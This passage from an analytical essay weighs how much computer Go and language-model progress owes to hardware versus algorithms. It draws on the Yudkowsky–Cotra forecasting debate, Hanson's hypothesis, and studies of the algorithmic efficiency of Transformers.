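The result is different if people in 1997 also had to train the network. Training AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, which would have taken the same PC about 17 million years, or a thousand such PCs 17,000 years. There would then be no new program to run on the old machine, so hardware's share would be 100% when the program changes first.

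These percentages are only illustrations, since the highest ratings come largely from self-play. But how much credit software gets depends on whether the trained network counts as software. People usually treat a network's weights as part of the program, although most of what they contain came from computation.

A commenter on Christiano's proposal made a similar point about KataGo, crediting its improvement over old programs to hardware that made neural networks practical. The commenter reasoned that the basic ideas behind both old and new programs were already old. According to the comment, KataGo held 5 dan on a Go server with one processor core and one playout per move, a rank that old programs could not reach even on large clusters. The comment gives no source, and its claim about old programs is too strong, since Crazy Stone and Zen had both held 6 dan on KGS with ordinary tree search.

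### The 2021 argument over old methods and AlphaGo

Go became a test case in an argument about forecasting AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when AI might become powerful enough to transform the economy, assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that applying this rate to the past implied that 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8–16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he considered absurd.

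The essay doesn't show how it gets 8–16. The natural calculation is

extra computation = 2^(years / halving time).

About nine years passed between 2006 and AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui. Over that period, a halving time of three years gives a factor of 8, and a halving time of two years gives a factor of 23. Yudkowsky's range corresponds to three or four halvings, so it leaves out the faster end of Cotra's assumption. The range is consistent with the essay's other figure, a 50-fold improvement between 2006 and 2021, which implies a halving time of about 2.7 years and a factor of 10 over nine years.

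Yudkowsky was very likely right that the older methods would have failed. Running on 32 CPUs, the 2015 version of Crazy Stone was 979 points weaker than Fan Hui, even though it was nine years newer than the challenge allows. Sixteen times the CPUs in AlphaGo's match cluster would be 9.2 doublings more, so Crazy Stone would have needed to gain 106 points per doubling to match Fan Hui. Pachi gained about 50 points per doubling at the top of its range on one machine, and less on a cluster. If each of AlphaGo's GPUs counted as 50 CPUs, Crazy Stone would have needed only 80 points per doubling, but that is still unlikely at such a scale.

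"AlphaGo's computing power" could also include training, which took as much GPU time as playing about 30,000 games. If an old program could use all that time on one game, it would get another 15 doublings of computing power. No one has measured how tree search performs with anywhere near that much.

It is less clear whether this counts against Cotra's assumption. *Biological Anchors* starts from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task fell 44-fold in seven years, then slows the rate to allow for harder tasks. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less computation new methods needed to reach an old level of performance, whereas Yudkowsky's challenge is to estimate how much computation old methods would need to reach a new level. For chess, Christiano answered "about 50 times" to the first question and "it can't be done" to the second.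 The challenge shows that a rate measured for the first question can't be used to answer the second, but it doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast as closer to an upper limit. He quoted Cotra's argument that once a known route to powerful AI is affordable, someone will probably take that route or a cheaper one. An upper limit can hold even if old methods fall behind new ones, but only if the known route works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. In Go, a limit based on 2006 methods would have been far too high to be useful.

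#### What new algorithms add

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the case for hardware in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that went into AI had grown by only a few. More computation improves programs directly, lets researchers run more experiments, and makes computation-heavy algorithms more attractive. He thought the chess tests and work by AI Impacts, OpenAI and Neil Thompson mostly showed hardware contributing more than software, particularly if software improvements made possible by hardware count as hardware.

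Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that constant labour doesn't mean constant algorithms. Labour affects how quickly algorithms improve, so a team that never grows can still improve its program every year. Kosoy also asked whether alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation.

Alpha-beta search looks ahead through both sides' possible moves, skipping those that cannot affect its choice. With perfect move ordering, it examines about the square root of the full number of lines of play. AlphaGo's developers put Go at roughly 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, or 10³⁶⁰ lines, so alpha-beta would still have to examine about 10¹⁸⁰. In principle, it could play perfectly and beat AlphaGo if it searched to the end of the game, but no physical computer could complete that search. Stopping early doesn't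 help much, because each further move of lookahead takes at least 16 times as much computation and the program still has to evaluate the position where it stops.

Mark Xu replied that extra computation helps every algorithm within some range, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it. In his view, new algorithms convert computation into performance somewhat better, but they mainly widen this range. Xu would therefore credit hardware with most of the progress, even though the new algorithms "unlocked" it. He also guessed that at low computation AlphaGo's methods might be worth no more than a tenfold increase over alpha-beta search, but said he did not know whether this was true.

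Tree search in Go fits Xu's account well, since it let programs make use of much more computation. The neural networks fit it poorly if only the compute used during play counts. AlphaGo's policy network took milliseconds per move and was still 1,086 points stronger than GNU Go, so the new methods gave a large advantage even with little compute. They fit better if training compute also counts, since earlier programs had almost no way to use a month on 50 GPUs to improve their play.

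In the invented table, Xu would credit hardware with the 600 points that need both changes, making hardware's share 70%. Someone who credits the new program for using the machine well would put hardware's share at 10%. More games between the programs could not settle this disagreement. The separate figures are more useful for forecasting than either share, because someone who expects chips to stop improving needs to know what better software can do on a fixed machine.

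Charlie Steiner objected that modern Stockfish beats older chess programs on equal hardware, until the machines are so old that it no longer fits in memory. In another comment he modelled a program's rating as the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, plus a steady gain from software. If computation C grows exponentially with time t, then, leaving out constants,

rating = log(log C) + t = log t + t.

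The rating then rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t is hardware's contribution and 1 is software's. Hardware's share is 1/(1 + t), which falls from nearly 1 at the start toward 0. This is only a sketch, and it assumes that all programs gain equally from hardware, but it shows how hardware's share can fall steadily even though neither hardware nor software has slowed down.

### Whether faster machines lead to better algorithms

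The tests above take the new program as given. But if programmers could write it only because they had faster computers, hardware also deserves part of the credit assigned to software.

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms seemed to improve at similar rates, within a factor of about two. The similarity is surprising because huge companies develop computer chips, while many small groups work on algorithms. In one of his examples, programs for a production-planning problem became 43 million times faster in 15 years. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Hanson also quoted a draft of Grace's survey, including the estimate of around half for Go, but that estimate is too uncertain to add much evidence that the rates are similar.

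Hanson considered several explanations:

- Both technologies are digital, so developers can use formal reasoning to improve them.
- Both depend on the same software tools.
- Better algorithms are what really drives progress in hardware.
- Faster hardware lets researchers test more ideas for algorithms.

Hanson thought the last explanation fit best. He later added that researchers may already know of better algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines, and switch to them as machines grow. If hardware is the cause, progress in algorithms should slow when progress in hardware slows. Hanson also expected methods that run on many processors at once to keep improving faster than methods that need one fast processor.

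Tree search seems to have become useful only once hardware was fast enough. Pachi ran 250,000 playouts in four seconds on 16 threads, or about 3,900 per second per thread. If processors doubled in speed every two years, a single core from 15 years earlier would have run about 1,300 in a minute. MoGo's self-play results imply that going from 1,300 to 250,000 playouts adds very roughly 1,800 Elo points, and perhaps half that against other kinds of program. Pachi was 867 points stronger than GNU Go in DeepMind's tournament, so on a PC from the mid-1990s it would have been no better than GNU Go, and possibly much worse.

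But the same calculation suggests that slow hardware only partly explains the delay. With the larger estimate, Pachi would have caught up with GNU Go after about three more doublings, around 2002, and with the smaller one it would already have been level in the mid-1990s. The first tree search programs were cruder than Pachi and needed more computation, which moves the date closer to 2006. Still, machines may have been fast enough for several years before anyone found the method.

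The case for crediting hardware is stronger for neural networks. Training AlphaGo's networks would have taken decades on the machines of 20 years earlier, so no one could have developed the program by trial and error at that time. Tree search and neural networks both suit parallel machines, as Hanson's prediction implies, but two advances in one game are weak evidence for a general rule.

KataGo is the best counterexample. It needed 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo on the same type of GPU, so better chips can't explain the improvement. Hardware still helped indirectly, because Wu's two-day tests of each technique would have been impractical on much slower machines. Go therefore supports a limited version of Hanson's explanation. Programmers needed enough computing power to find and use the new methods, but once they had it, algorithms could improve much faster than chips.

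### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

Recent work on language models has directly tested whether new algorithms help more on bigger machines. Earlier, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It treated the saving as the same at every scale, because allowing the returns to scale to change over time barely changed how well its models fitted the data.

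*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that gave a different answer. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues trained small language models with and without a series of improvements, which together reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 10. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured saving was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Those effects included the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

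The Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in computation. A better balance between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold reduction. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold reduction on a logarithmic scale.

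Whether algorithms or hardware improved more depends on the scale of training. Moore's law gives about a 32-fold improvement in ten years. Algorithms improved by perhaps 20-fold at a small training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, and by far more at the largest budgets. The same may be true in Go, where Wu suspected that KataGo's techniques would have saved more computation in longer training runs.

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same further improvement. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with size. But they are always twice as efficient as a Transformer without the improvement.

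The large totals are much less certain than the small-scale results. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate to budgets many thousands of times larger. Better settings for the LSTM could also shrink the gap. But the experiments varied scale and algorithm separately. In the historical data, bigger budgets and newer algorithms arrived together, so a gain that depended on scale could easily look like steady progress over time.

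Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that the gains have favoured large scale. Let C be capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. The usual model is C = A × T, in which doubling either input doubles the result. They contrast it with an extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A alone to 100 leaves C at 100, because there is too little computation for the better algorithm to use. Raising T alone to 100 increases C to 1,000, and raising both increases it to 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share of the total gain is 50% if T is raised first and 100% if T is raised second.

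Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use more computation. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for different improvements. KataGo is a small example of this. DeepMind could use thousands of TPUs and had less reason to economise, while KataGo's developer, Wu, had about 27 GPUs and found ways to train a strong program with them.
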